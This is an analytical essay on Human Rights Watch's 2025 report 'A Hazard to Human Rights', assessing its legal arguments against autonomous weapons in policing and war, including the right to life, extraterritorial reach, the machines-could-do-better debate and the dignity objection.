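# Human Rights Watch's 2025 report "A Hazard to Human Rights" on autonomous weapons

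## The report and the law it applies

*A Hazard to Human Rights* is a 61-page legal analysis of autonomous weapons systems, which, once switched on, select targets from sensor data and attack them without a person approving each attack. Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation that investigates abuses around the world, published it on 28 April 2025 with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. Its central claim is that such weapons would breach six obligations and principles of human rights law, in both policing and war, and that states should therefore negotiate a treaty to prohibit some of them and regulate the rest.

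The lead author, Bonnie Docherty, works for both publishers, as senior arms advisor at Human Rights Watch and as a lecturer on law at the Harvard clinic. The report was timed for the first UN General Assembly meeting on these weapons, on 12 and 13 May. Docherty was to present it in New York alongside the meeting, two weeks after publication, according to the press release *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Human Rights Watch also co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 civil society organisations that campaigns for a treaty. The report is advocacy and gives the opposing case less room than a neutral survey would, though that doesn't make any particular argument wrong.

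Docherty works from treaties, UN reports, court decisions and published research by philosophers, computer scientists and security scholars. The report involved no field investigation or weapons testing. Working from documents is the normal way to study what the law requires, but it means that all the evidence about what machines can do is second-hand, and some of it comes from a neighbouring field. The claim that autonomous weapons would misidentify some groups more often than others, for instance, is an inference from other researchers' tests of commercial face-analysis software.

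Parts of the report's argument are much older. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, which the same two institutions released in November 2012, dealt mainly with the laws of war. Harvard Law School named Docherty as its lead author too. It covered "fully autonomous weapons", which did not yet exist but which many experts expected within 20 to 30 years, and called for an outright ban. Human Rights Watch's 26-page *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) extended the argument to policing and dealt with the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. The 2025 report keeps those three, often in nearly the same words, and adds peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy. It also covers a wider range of weapons, so it no longer calls for a ban on all of them.

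### The weapons

After an operator activates an autonomous weapons system, cameras, radar or heat sensors feed data to its software. When the software classifies something as a target, the weapon fires without anyone approving or reviewing the choice. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, used almost the same definition in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, which described systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further human intervention."

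Docherty's examples of weapons that already have some autonomy include Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets; the US Phalanx, a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles; and loitering munitions, one-way attack drones that stay in the air searching for a target. She uses them to show that such weapons have so far been limited in what they target, how long they run and how large an area they cover.

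In 2012 Human Rights Watch classed both Iron Dome and the Phalanx as "automatic", a step short of full autonomy, and described an Iron Dome operator who must decide at once whether to give the command to fire. If the system works that way, a person approves each attack, and Iron Dome falls outside the 2025 report's definition. The Phalanx is a clearer example, since the US Navy describes it as able to run the whole sequence from search to kill by itself.

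Remotely piloted drones such as the Predator and the Reaper differ from autonomous weapons because a person, perhaps on the other side of the world, decides whether to shoot. Sometimes the difference is only a setting. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot detects people by heat and motion along the border with the North. It needed a human command to fire when Human Rights Watch described it in 2012, but an engineering journal reported that it also had a mode in which it could fire without one.

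The definition also excludes decision support systems, which suggest or rank targets for people who then decide. Some of these programs locate individuals through their mobile phones. Militaries already use such systems, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes military adoption of AI as "now a global phenomenon". Docherty repeatedly cites their failings as a warning, because an autonomous weapon would identify targets by the same processes. The failings are fair evidence about errors of identification, but they don't show how many of those errors human reviewers now catch, and therefore how much worse the results would be without human review.

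The line between weapons to prohibit and weapons to regulate depends largely on *meaningful human control*. Roughly, this means people understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power over it, to determine when, where, how and against whom it applies force. Docherty lists three groups of components: an operator who understands the system; technology that is predictable, reliable and open to intervention; and limits on the area, duration and types of target. She does not say how much of each is enough, and the term's exact meaning remains disputed.

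People can have meaningful control over a weapon without approving each shot. A Phalanx that fires only at fast objects closing on its own ship, for example, may be under tight control although nobody approves the individual burst. The power to veto a shot, however, can give an operator almost no control. *Losing Humanity* quotes the defence analyst Peter Singer on the land-based version of the Phalanx, whose operators have about half a second to override the machine and are seldom willing to challenge it.

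### Two bodies of law

International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules on what states owe to individuals. The main treaty behind Docherty's argument is the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), whose Article 6 forbids the arbitrary taking of life. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the Covenant and publishes *general comments*, which are extended interpretations of individual provisions. Much of Docherty's case depends on these comments, which carry authority but do not bind states as the treaty itself does.

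Humanitarian law, also known as the laws of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. The legal scholar William Schabas writes that it "tolerates the taking of human life during armed conflict". Its principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, and its principle of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Within those limits, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, provided the fighter has not surrendered or been put out of action by wounds. Under human rights law, a police officer who did the same to a suspect would have killed arbitrarily.

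Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 mostly under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty about the means of warfare, so they have mostly asked whether the weapons could comply with the laws of war. "A Hazard to Human Rights" uses human rights law because Docherty expects the weapons to spread to "law enforcement operations, border control, and other circumstances" outside armed conflict, where human rights law applies and the laws of war do not. Human rights law is also generally stricter about lethal force, as Human Rights Watch had pointed out in 2014, so a machine that would be lawful on the battlefield might still be unlawful on a city street.

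### How far human rights law reaches

Docherty also makes the stronger claim that human rights law covers "all circumstances" relevant to the use and development of these weapons, because it applies in both peace and war. That is defensible as a claim about where the law applies, but it is misleading about how much the law adds in peace and in war.

The Covenant forbids arbitrary killing in war as in peace, but it does not define "arbitrary". Lawyers fill the gap with *lex specialis*, the principle that where two bodies of law overlap, the more specific one governs. In the conduct of hostilities, that is humanitarian law. A strike that respects distinction and proportionality is therefore, in the Committee's words, "in general, not arbitrary", while a strike that breaks those rules also violates the right to life. Todeschini (2019), in *The Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36*,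 traces this use of humanitarian law to the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, and the continued application of human rights law in war to its later opinion on Israel's wall. Docherty accepts the principle, but it implies that on the battlefield human rights law adds very little to humanitarian law on whether a machine may fire.

The Covenant adds mostly to what states must do after an attack. Todeschini notes that domestic courts tend to reject victims' claims for reparation that rest on humanitarian law alone, whereas the Covenant obliges states to provide a remedy. It also sets more demanding standards for investigating deaths. The Committee reads the Covenant to mean that an unlawful attack can violate the right to life by endangering civilians even if it kills none of them, so a weapon's near misses would count.

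It is harder to determine which law applies when fighters blend into a violent demonstration. The fighters may be lawful targets under the laws of war, while human rights law governs force against everyone else. The International Committee of the Red Cross has suggested that it might be right to treat the whole situation as policing if the two groups are too difficult to tell apart. Todeschini faults the Human Rights Committee for not saying more clearly which rules apply when. With an autonomous weapon, someone has to decide which rules apply before switching it on, and the crowd may change after that.

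The Covenant never lets states suspend the right to life, but it does let them suspend some other rights, including peaceful assembly and privacy, when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation. Those two are among the three rights and principles new in the 2025 report, and they are weakest in the kind of crisis in which a government might use autonomous weapons.

States disagree mainly about whether the Covenant applies outside a party's own territory. Article 2(1) requires each party to respect and ensure the rights of all individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". In 1995 Conrad Harper, then the US State Department's Legal Adviser, told the Committee that a person must meet both conditions to be protected. On that reading, the United States could not breach the Covenant by killing someone outside its territory with an autonomous weapon.

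The most thorough reply came from Harper's own office, in the US State Department's *Memorandum Opinion on the Geographic Scope of the International Covenant* (2010). The Legal Adviser, Harold Koh, found the sentence ambiguous in two ways. The word "and" need not mean that both conditions must be met, and the territorial limit need not apply to both verbs. Koh preferred a reading in which a state must itself *respect* rights wherever it exercises authority or effective control over a person or situation, but must *ensure* them, by protecting people against others, only within its territory. He judged the 1995 position "no longer tenable". The International Court of Justice, in two opinions, the Committee and several close allies had all disagreed with it.

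The US government still held to its earlier reading of the Covenant in *Observations of the United States of America* (2014), and in *Information received from the United States of America on follow-up* (2017) it restated a "long-standing and fundamental disagreement" with the Committee. Just Security, a forum on national security law, reports that Canada also disputes the test of effective control. In the 2017 reply, the United States accepts that armed conflict does not suspend the Covenant where it otherwise applies. It disagrees with the Committee about where the Covenant applies and how far the laws of war displace human rights law in a conflict.

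The UN Human Rights Committee has gone further than Koh. Its general comment on the right to life extends a state's duties to people outside any territory it controls, if its military or other activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Sending an autonomous weapon over a foreign town would seem to meet that test, because its operators could foresee that it might kill people, even if they did not foresee whom it would select.

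Most of the authorities cited on either side support applying the Covenant abroad to some extent. But the United States, the leading objector, is also a leader in developing these weapons, by Docherty's account, so it matters how her argument would fare if the objection succeeded. Her argument about domestic policing would be unaffected, because everyone agrees that the Covenant applies at home. In combat abroad, humanitarian law would still supply the targeting rules, and she would lose mainly the Covenant's requirements on remedies and investigations. The serious gap would be in lethal force abroad outside any armed conflict, such as some counter-terrorism strikes. The laws of war do not apply there, and on the American reading neither does the Covenant. That would leave only the right to life in customary law, and a government could also dispute whether that right applies abroad.

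The 2017 reply also denies that "necessity" and "proportionality" are binding tests for the use of force under Article 6, and Docherty's account of lawful policing relies on both.

### The six rights and principles

Docherty's six objections, in her order, are these:

- Right to life: machines could not reliably judge when force is necessary, how much is proportionate, or whether killing is the last resort.
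- Peaceful assembly: they could not tell peaceful protesters from violent ones, and fear of them would keep people at home.
- Human dignity: a machine cannot grasp the value of the life it takes, and treats its target as data.
- Non-discrimination: bias in design and training data would expose some groups to more errors than others.
- Privacy: building and running AI-based weapons would require mass surveillance.
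- Right to a remedy: after an unlawful killing there may be nobody whom a court can fairly hold responsible.

These claims are of different kinds, and different evidence bears on them. Some concern the technology of 2025. Docherty writes that a machine might misread signs of danger "at least at this point", a problem that better sensors or software could fix. The dignity objection is meant to hold for any machine, including one that never made a mistake, so no test of performance could refute it. Much of the argument about the right to life falls between these two kinds because it is a forecast. Docherty writes that it seems "implausible" that such systems could *ever* carry out the tasks that the right demands.

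Forecasts of this sort need fresh support as the technology changes, and the 2025 report does not always provide it. The 2014 report said that "at present there is little prospect" of a machine that could talk a person down and defuse a standoff. The 2025 report repeats those words to make the same point, although software that converses with people had improved greatly in the eleven years between the reports.

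## Whether a machine can use force lawfully in policing and in war

A police killing is arbitrary, and so breaches the right to life, unless the force was necessary, proportionate to the threat and a last resort. These tests come from the UN General Assembly's *Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials* (1979) and the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), neither of which is a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls both documents soft law but notes that human rights bodies have often used them to decide whether force was arbitrary. According to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, many of their main rules are now widely considered binding. This supports Docherty against the US position that necessity and proportionality are not binding tests, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

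### The tests in policing

Suppose police have posted an armed robot outside a block of flats, and it can fire without an officer's approval. A man in obvious distress is pacing the pavement at night, holding a steel wrench. He shouts at a neighbour, ignores an order to stop and walks towards her.

Whether force is necessary depends on what the man with the wrench is about to do. The United Nations principles allow police to shoot only to meet an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few related cases, such as arresting someone who presents that danger *and* resists. (Docherty misquotes this condition with "or" instead of "and", which would make the exception much wider.) Software might well recognise the wrench, and Human Rights Watch acknowledges that companies already sell video systems that they claim can identify weapons. Docherty doubts that software could combine the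 wrench with the man's tone of voice and expression to work out what he intends. She argues that a police officer can relate to him as a fellow human being, which helps the officer read him. The man may also not know how to behave in front of a robot. If it frightens him and the software classifies his fear as aggression, the weapon will be responding to a threat it helped to create.

Even if the threat is real, officers must use force in proportion to it, show restraint and minimise injury. An officer might consider the man's mental state, his demands and how far away the neighbour is, and decide that a shield is enough. Docherty doubts that a machine could do this in a situation that its programming or training did not cover. She concedes that a robot would not shoot out of fear or anger. But it would also lack the inhibition against killing that most people feel, which she treats as both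 a safeguard against excessive force and a part of human dignity.

Last resort means that police must try non-violent means first, as far as possible. The principles ask states to train officers in persuasion, negotiation and mediation. An officer might ask the man's name, send the neighbour indoors and wait. Of Docherty's doubts about machines, progress in conversational software has most weakened the one about defusing a standoff. Still, the man has to trust whoever is talking to him, and he may not trust a robot that can shoot him. A human negotiator could speak through the robot's loudspeaker, but then someone would be available to approve or forbid the shot, and there would be little reason to let the robot fire by itself.

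The tests also share their inputs, so one error can affect them all. If software mistakes panic for aggression, the threat will seem greater, more force will seem proportionate and talking will seem pointless. Human officers make the same kind of mistake, but every robot running the same software would tend to make it in the same circumstances.

### Protests and the two general comments

At a protest, the software would have to do all this for hundreds of people at once. Violent protesters mix with peaceful ones, who may push and shove, cover their faces or carry gas masks and mock weapons as part of their message. Someone throwing a punch may be defending himself against a counter-protester. Human Rights Watch cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which requires the authorities to "spare no effort" to tell violent people from peaceful ones. Docherty argues that this takes knowledge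 of the protest's political history and the participants' reputations, and that nobody could program or train a machine for every combination.

General Comment 37, the United Nations Human Rights Committee's 2020 interpretation of the right of peaceful assembly, allows police to disperse an assembly only in exceptional cases. They may do so if the assembly is no longer peaceful, or if there is clear evidence of imminent serious violence that milder measures, such as targeted arrests, could not handle. As a rule, they may disperse a peaceful assembly for disruption only if the disruption is "serious and sustained". Only a duly authorised official may order a dispersal. Police may never use firearms simply to disperse people. They may fire only at specific individuals, and only when strictly necessary to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

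Docherty also expects the weapons to deter people from protesting, even if police never fire them. She quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power much as fear of the police and the army already does. This is plausible, but the evidence is by analogy with police forces and with surveillance drones, which governments have used to record protesters in France, Hong Kong and the Occupied Palestinian Territory. Better software might not reduce the fear, because a weapon that could reliably pick one person out of a crowd might frighten protesters more than a less accurate one.

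The UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 General Comment 36, on the right to life, opposed developing or using autonomous weapons unless someone has first shown that their use would respect the right to life and the rest of international law. This condition applies in both war and peace. It puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, but a state could in principle meet it. The Committee's General Comment 37 has no such exception. Under it, fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force against participants "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly."

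The Committee probably went further in 2020 for practical reasons. General Comment 36 applies to all autonomous weapons in all settings, whereas the law on protests already makes firearms unsuitable for nearly everything police do there, so a flat ban restricts states very little. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019) records that members thought the weapons were not yet available but wanted the text to cover future developments.

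The ban is narrower than the one the UN Human Rights Committee first discussed. The Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019) shows that the draft covered "lethal or less-lethal force". The final version mentions only lethal force, so it would not cover a robot that launched tear gas by itself. The ordinary rules would still allow tear gas only as a last resort, after a spoken warning and time for people to leave.

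Docherty cites both this comment and a 2016 report by two UN experts, Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, which had recommended a similar prohibition. The two sources are not fully independent, because Heyns led the drafting of General Comment 37 and its sentence on autonomous weapons has a footnote to the 2016 report. However, the whole Committee adopted the comment.

### The tests in war

Much of the difficulty in the street example disappears in combat, where the laws of war determine which killings are arbitrary. A machine attacking uniformed troops or tanks would not have to judge whether an attack was imminent or try talking first. Proportionality also means something different in war. Police must weigh the harm to the man with the wrench against the danger he presents, but in war the rule protects civilians, and the fighter's own life does not count.

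Fighters in many recent wars wear no uniform, so telling them from civilians may depend on reading their behaviour, and Docherty doubts that a machine can understand context and intention. She also thinks it unlikely that engineers could design a machine to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in situations that nobody anticipated.

The difficulty of using force lawfully varies greatly with the setting. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) gives one of the roboticist Ronald Arkin's examples, in which a robot aircraft holds its fire when it finds a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered, then attacks another tank in a more remote place. A machine that could recognise tanks but not civilians might lawfully attack the second tank, as long as its operators had good reason to believe that no civilians were nearby.

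Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College writing in a personal capacity, based his reply to *Losing Humanity* on a similar distinction. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) accused Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops, whereas a rifle is lawful even though a soldier can use it to murder a civilian. He argued that some autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves, but that lawyers must judge them case by case. He added that if the machines could not meet the legal standards, they would already be unlawful without a new treaty. In his view, banning them all on speculation about their future form would rule out any that might harm fewer civilians than existing weapons.

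Part of Schmitt's reply is out of date. He thought a ban premature because no such weapons had "even left the drawing board", but in 2026 Human Rights Watch listed several loitering munitions with AI in their critical functions, including Russia's Lancet and Israel's Harpy. The organization has also stopped asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, though it still wants to prohibit all those that target people, wherever they operate. Schmitt's distinction is a reason not to base that prohibition on accuracy alone, because a weapon that would be reckless in a town might be lawful against troops in an empty desert.

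### The claim that machines could do better

Arkin begins *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* with the record of human soldiers, which he calls "rather dismal". He cites a US Army survey of more than 1,700 soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten reported unnecessarily hitting or kicking civilians or damaging their property. Those who were stressed, angry or mourning colleagues were more likely to report mistreating civilians, according to ASIS International. The survey relied on what troops would admit. It supports Arkin's claim that emotion goes with abuse, but it cannot show that a machine would do better.

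Arkin bases that claim on how engineers could design a robot. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. It could combine data from more sensors than a person can, and do so faster. It also need not share the human habit of fitting new information to an existing belief, which he links to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But automated classification has also failed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries misclassified a British jet and a US Navy jet as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

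Arkin is more cautious than his reputation as the leading optimist suggests. He thinks machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily." His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and there was still no solution to the problem of recognising people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, which is very close to General Comment 36's position. He objects to a permanent ban imposed before research has shown whether the machines could save civilians. He argues that if they could, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

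The United States made a related case to the Convention on Conventional Weapons in a 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Its examples include munitions that destroy or disarm themselves, software that improves commanders' awareness of civilians, more precise guidance, and robots that reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. These benefits are real, but most don't require a machine to choose a human target. For example, a shell that disarms itself after missing is safer whether a person or a machine selected the target.

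The same difficulty affects much of Arkin's case. An operator hundreds of miles away is not in physical danger either, and can have the same sensors and software warnings, so a remotely operated robot has most of the advantages that an autonomous one has over a frightened soldier. Arkin answers in part that drone crews have also killed civilians by mistake, so distance doesn't eliminate errors of human judgement. That is true, but it makes the remote operator, not the soldier under fire, the right person to compare with the machine.

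Arkin writes about war, but his point about self-preservation also matters in policing. Police may shoot in self-defence, but a robot has no life to defend, so the robot outside the flats could let the man hit it with the wrench. This removes one of the main occasions for shooting by mistake and one of the main legal grounds for arming the robot.

### Which standard, and for how long

Docherty replies briefly to the comparison with people. Human Rights Watch concedes that soldiers and police officers violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but says that people can and do uphold the rights of others every day, and can understand and face the consequences when they fail. By contrast, it calls many of the concerns about the machines "intrinsic and immutable." This doesn't directly answer Arkin's argument. If a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers would have, the soldiers' ability to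 spare people would not help those they would have killed. The reply works better as an argument about moral agency and responsibility than about how often people or machines would kill unlawfully.

Arkin compares machines with how soldiers actually behave, whereas Docherty compares them with what the law requires. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, also centres on the comparison with soldiers, and calls scholars who insist that machines will never comply "techno-pessimists". Heller argued separately in 2023 that critics compare the machines with an idealised human who sees clearly and keeps calm. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he replied to three of his critics and doubted that they would ever agree.

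Docherty has the stronger legal argument. The three tests apply to each use of force, and a police department cannot excuse killing the man with the wrench on the grounds that its robots kill fewer people on average than its officers. But the law does allow for some mistakes. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, can accept an officer's honest mistake if there were good reasons for the belief at the time. Software has no honest beliefs, so a court would presumably have to ask whether the people who deployed it had good reason to expect lawful results. The court could hardly answer that without an error rate, and it would be hard to decide what rate to tolerate without looking at how well people do. Human performance will therefore probably help determine what the legal rule requires of a machine, though it can't replace the rule.

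They also disagree about whether the machines' limitations are permanent, and Docherty is more certain in her summary than in her chapters. In the summary, she writes that the machines' use of force "would be arbitrary and unlawful". In the chapters, she calls it "unlikely" that a machine could ever interpret people as well as a person does, and "doubtful" that it could determine proportionate force. The chapters support a strong presumption against the weapons, but they don't establish the summary's unqualified conclusion.

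She expects the limits to last partly because she thinks a system without emotions could not predict those of others. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests*, provide some evidence against this. They gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, and the models averaged 81 per cent correct, against 56 per cent for the people in the original studies. So software can answer some questions about feelings well, presumably without having any. But the questions were short written descriptions with multiple-choice answers. Somebody had already put each scene into words and picked out what mattered, which is most of what the robot outside the flats would have to do for itself, in the dark, with a man who may be hiding his intentions.

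Even a very accurate threat detector would raise mostly false alarms if attackers were rare enough. To take invented figures, suppose that one in every 1,000 people whom armed robots encounter is about to attack someone, and that the software is right 99 per cent of the time about attackers and harmless people alike. Among 1,000 people, it would almost certainly flag the attacker, but it would also flag about ten harmless people, so roughly ten out of every eleven alarms would be false. Police officers face the same problem, but an officer can treat an alarm as a reason to look again.

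### Evidence from targeting software

The closest real-world evidence comes from decision support systems, whose suggestions people review before an attack. Human Rights Watch examined four digital tools that Israel has used in Gaza. One tracks mobile phones to monitor whether residents have left an area. The Gospel generates lists of buildings to attack, Lavender rates people by their suspected links to armed groups, and Where's Daddy? signals when a suspect has reached a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch found that the tools rely on faulty data and rough approximations, which increases the risk of civilian harm, but it did not measure how often the tools were wrong.

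Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that an internal check had found Lavender wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that they often spent around 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as aids for analysts.

If the officers' account is right, it supports Docherty's doubts about identification but complicates her contrast between machines and people, since a person reviewing a target for 20 seconds may catch very little. In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch warned of *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it may be wrong, and of attacks too fast for meaningful checks. It called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states can ensure that people make informed decisions and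 that the systems are reliable and explainable. The briefing does not cover autonomous weapons, for which the organisation wants a separate treaty, but its argument implies that requiring a person to approve each attack would not be enough.

### Armed police robots

Police have killed with a robot, but in the best-known case the robot was not autonomous. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers. After negotiations failed, police sent a bomb-disposal robot towards him carrying about a pound of explosive and detonated it, killing him. Officers steered the robot and decided when to set off the charge. In 2022 San Francisco's legislators voted to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

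In 2022, the Associated Press reported on a system closer to autonomy in the occupied West Bank. Israel had installed turrets that used AI to track targets and could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at Palestinian protesters, but soldiers operated them remotely. Docherty cites no case of police using an autonomous weapon against anyone, and none is publicly documented. In her chapters on policing, she is therefore warning about a use that governments have not yet adopted.

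### A test of the claim

Most of the disagreement about performance could be tested without arming a machine. Researchers could run the software on live footage from real police encounters and record when it would have fired. Remote operators would watch the same footage and record when they would have fired. A panel of lawyers and police trainers would then judge each decision against the three tests, without knowing which ones came from the software. Footage cannot show how a frightened person reacts to the robot itself, so researchers would have to study that in staged encounters with actors. A military version could compare the software with drone crews.

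If officers wrongly used lethal force in one of every 10,000 comparable encounters, a trial would need about 30,000 encounters with no wrongful decisions by the software for researchers to be 95 per cent confident that its rate was no higher. If a system achieved this, including in situations absent from its training data, it would refute the claim that no machine could pass the legal tests. A failure would be evidence only against the system that failed. States would still have to decide how many wrongful killings by a machine they would accept.

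## Whether killing by machine violates dignity and discriminates

Even a machine that never hit the wrong person would, in Docherty's view, violate the dignity of the people it killed. By dignity, Human Rights Watch means the inherent worth that every human being has and cannot lose. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a killing respects the victim's dignity depends on the process behind it, and not only on the outcome.
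2. That process respects dignity only if whoever carries it out understands the value of a life and what its loss means.
3. A machine cannot understand either.
4. So a killing that a machine decides on violates the victim's dignity, even if the victim was a lawful target and the machine made no mistake.

A court would find dignity harder to apply than the rules on force, because few treaties make it a right of its own. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, notes that the Covenant mentions dignity only in passing, while the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights explicitly makes it a right. Docherty calls dignity a principle that underlies the other rights.

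### Why a machine would fail

Docherty argues that a machine cannot grasp the value of a life. She quotes Asaro, who thinks people can because they have known loss and will die themselves. A soldier may agonise before firing and carry the memory for years, whereas an autonomous weapon fires according to its programming.

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) distinguished whether a machine could make decisions about killing to an acceptable standard from whether it should make them at all. He compared war with the courts, where people on trial have a right to put their case to someone who can understand it. Asaro would not accept a computer in that role, however well it performed. Likewise, he argued that even if software could tell civilians from fighters better than any soldier, armies should give it to soldiers as an aid, and a person should still make each decision.

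Machines also lack compassion. Heyns writes that an attack now goes ahead only if the law allows it and a human also thinks it warranted. An autonomous weapon removes the second condition. His example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943 and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down. But emotion also leads soldiers to abuse people, as Arkin's evidence about angry and grieving troops suggested. Compassion is therefore a reason to keep humans involved only if mercy outweighs cruelty overall, which would make the argument depend on outcomes. Heyns replies that, whatever the balance, someone facing a human enemy can at least hope for mercy, even if none comes, and he thinks a world without that hope would be bleaker.

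Campaigners call Docherty's remaining objection *digital dehumanization*. The weapon attacks whatever matches a target profile, which is made up of proxies such as weight, heat or sound. Its developers wrote or trained the profile earlier, without any particular person in mind, so no one considers the victim as an individual either then or when the weapon fires. Heyns describes this as reducing people to "the 0's and 1's of the digital code". The problem is not unique to autonomous weapons, however. The targeting tools used in Gaza also turn people into scores, and an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has hardly treated that person as an individual.

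Docherty also finds a basis for dignity in the laws of war, in the Martens Clause. Where no treaty protects civilians and combatants, the clause keeps them under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". She reads the principles of humanity as requiring respect for dignity. Human Rights Watch has cited opinion surveys and experts' open letters as evidence of the public conscience.

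### Whether the machine's choice adds a wrong

A lawful target dies whether a person or a machine chose him, and Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, doubts that the machine's choice does him a separate injury. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, gives the fullest account of Birnbacher's objections. Birnbacher holds that dignity belongs to individuals and implies a short list of basic rights, including the right not to suffer severe humiliation. He complains that people stretch the word to cover the whole human species, all of morality, or their own revulsion. On his account, autonomous weapons can violate civilians' dignity by making them live in dread of attacks they can neither predict nor escape, but so can remotely piloted drones. He largely leaves soldiers out because they know what war involves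 and may be able to opt out, though this reason is weak for conscripts.

Heyns replies that how a person is killed matters even when the killing is lawful. He notes that international law prohibits beheading and stoning even where it permits execution. The comparison is poor because those methods change what the victim suffers, whereas a rocket, as he concedes in a footnote, kills in the same way whether a human or a computer releases it.

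His comparison with the mandatory death penalty is much better. If a statute requires judges to sentence everyone convicted of a certain crime to death, the execution may be identical to one that a judge chose after weighing the case. Human rights lawyers still widely regard such statutes as a violation of the right to life, because nobody has considered whether this particular person should die. So the law does sometimes condemn a killing for the process that led to it, even if a better process would have had the same result. This supports the premise that process matters, but mainly in policing, because in war a soldier is allowed to shoot someone just for being an enemy.

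Artillery and mines are a serious problem for the dignity argument. A gun crew fires at map coordinates, often without seeing who is there, and the shell kills whoever is standing where it lands. A mine may lie in the ground for years before exploding under anyone who steps on it. Neither a shell nor a mine can understand the value of life, and nobody deliberates about the victim at the moment of impact. If dignity requires deliberation at that moment, armies have been violating it for centuries. If thinking about the attack beforehand is enough, a commander who thinks just as carefully before launching an autonomous weapon would seem to meet the requirement.

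Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a gun crew chooses what to hit, while a commander who uses an autonomous weapon leaves part of that choice to software. The longer the weapon searches and the wider the area, the less the commander knows about whom it will kill. This difference is real but one of degree, as Heyns more or less accepts. He requires human deliberation somewhere in the process, though not necessarily for every shot. He thinks people might keep meaningful control over a weapon that enters a building to kill a military commander they have already identified. Asaro is stricter and wants a considered human decision in each use of force. Mines are a weaker objection to the argument, because its defenders can condemn them too.

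According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, the general problem with the dignity objection is that opponents have not agreed on a property that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always offends dignity. Koch, in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, adds that imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly without medical care, so a machine that killed at once might be an improvement.

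Sharkey, an ally of the campaign, believes that autonomous weapons offend dignity. But other weapons do too, and people disagree so much about what dignity means that she advises against resting a ban on it alone. She puts more weight on the inability of machines to tell civilians from fighters. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends putting more weight on dignity, because better technology could defeat the argument about recognising civilians, and because that argument implies that killing soldiers by machine is acceptable so long as civilians come to no harm. The appeal to dignity, however, will not persuade anyone who lacks the intuition behind it. Docherty uses both arguments.

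Heyns admits that a ban based on this principle would lead to more deaths if machines became better than soldiers at sparing civilians. He answers that human rights law forbids torture even when torture might save lives, and that it protects a dignified life, not merely a biological one. His position is consistent, but civilians would have to accept a greater risk of death, partly to protect the dignity of enemy soldiers.

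### Whether evidence could settle it

No experiment could show whether the process behind a killing matters in itself. Koch observes that dignity is not an empirical characteristic of human beings. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) illustrates the difficulty with a drone that can switch between human control and autonomy. Outsiders who saw it kill someone could not tell whether it had violated that person's dignity. This weakens the dignity objection less than it seems to, since a bystander often can't tell a murder from an accident either, and the difference still matters.

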